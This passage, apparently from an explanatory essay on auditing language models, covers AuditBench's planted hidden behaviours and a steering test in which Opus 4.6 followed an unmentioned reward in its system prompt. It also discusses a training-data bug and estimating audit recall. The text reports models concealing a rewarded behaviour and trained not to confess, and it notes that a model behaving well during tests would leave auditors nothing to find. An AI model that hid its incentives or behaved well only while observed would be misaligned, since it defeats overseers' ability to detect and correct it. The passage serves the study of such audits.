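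Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run a causal test on a much simpler case. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. The test shows that a description can identify something that affects the model's choice, though here the researchers had written the reward themselves.

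### Unknown to the investigator or unknown to everyone

The person who plants a behaviour knows what it is, even though the investigator does not. AuditBench had to describe each of its 14 behaviours in a sentence, generate training data from the description, and give the description to a judge that could recognise a correct guess. It also tuned its tools by checking whether their output pointed to the known answer. None of this would be possible for a threat that nobody had thought of. The score therefore measures how well an agent finds the sort of thing people can already describe.

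Planting a fault also leaves traces that a natural one might not. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose problems developed gradually. Their best tool worked especially well on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%, because continuing raw text resembles that training. A model that posed a real threat would probably not have been trained on thousands of documents describing the problem.

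AuditBench also contained a fault that Sheshadri and colleagues had not planted. They used a language model to search 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for any behaviour other than the intended one. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model under test finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stricter training against confession. The cause was a bug in that training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the rate for the worst-affected model fell from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false positives. They then repeated all their experiments.

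The same check flagged other strange behaviours, but none recurred reliably when the team sampled about 17,000 more responses. The one real fault was also easy to see in the text, like the foreign-language answers and the copying on Commit0. Most of the faults that nobody expected in these audits were mistakes in training data, tasks or benchmarks, and investigators usually noticed them through the model's behaviour. These cases are evidence that investigators can find faults they did not foresee, but not that they could find a plan a model was hiding. A model that behaved well throughout its tests would produce no odd transcript for them to start from.

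It is also unknown what share of Opus 4.6's unplanned faults the audit caught, because nobody knows how many there were. AuditBench can report a success rate because its designers know how many behaviours there are to find. Two teams could make a rough estimate by auditing the same model separately. If the first found 10 faults, the second found 8, and 4 were on both lists, then the first team caught 4 of the second's 8, which suggests a recall of about 50% and a total of about 20 faults. This assumes that the teams' findings are independent. If both use the same tools and notice the same obvious faults, the estimated recall will be too high, and the estimate will not account for faults that neither team's methods can detect.
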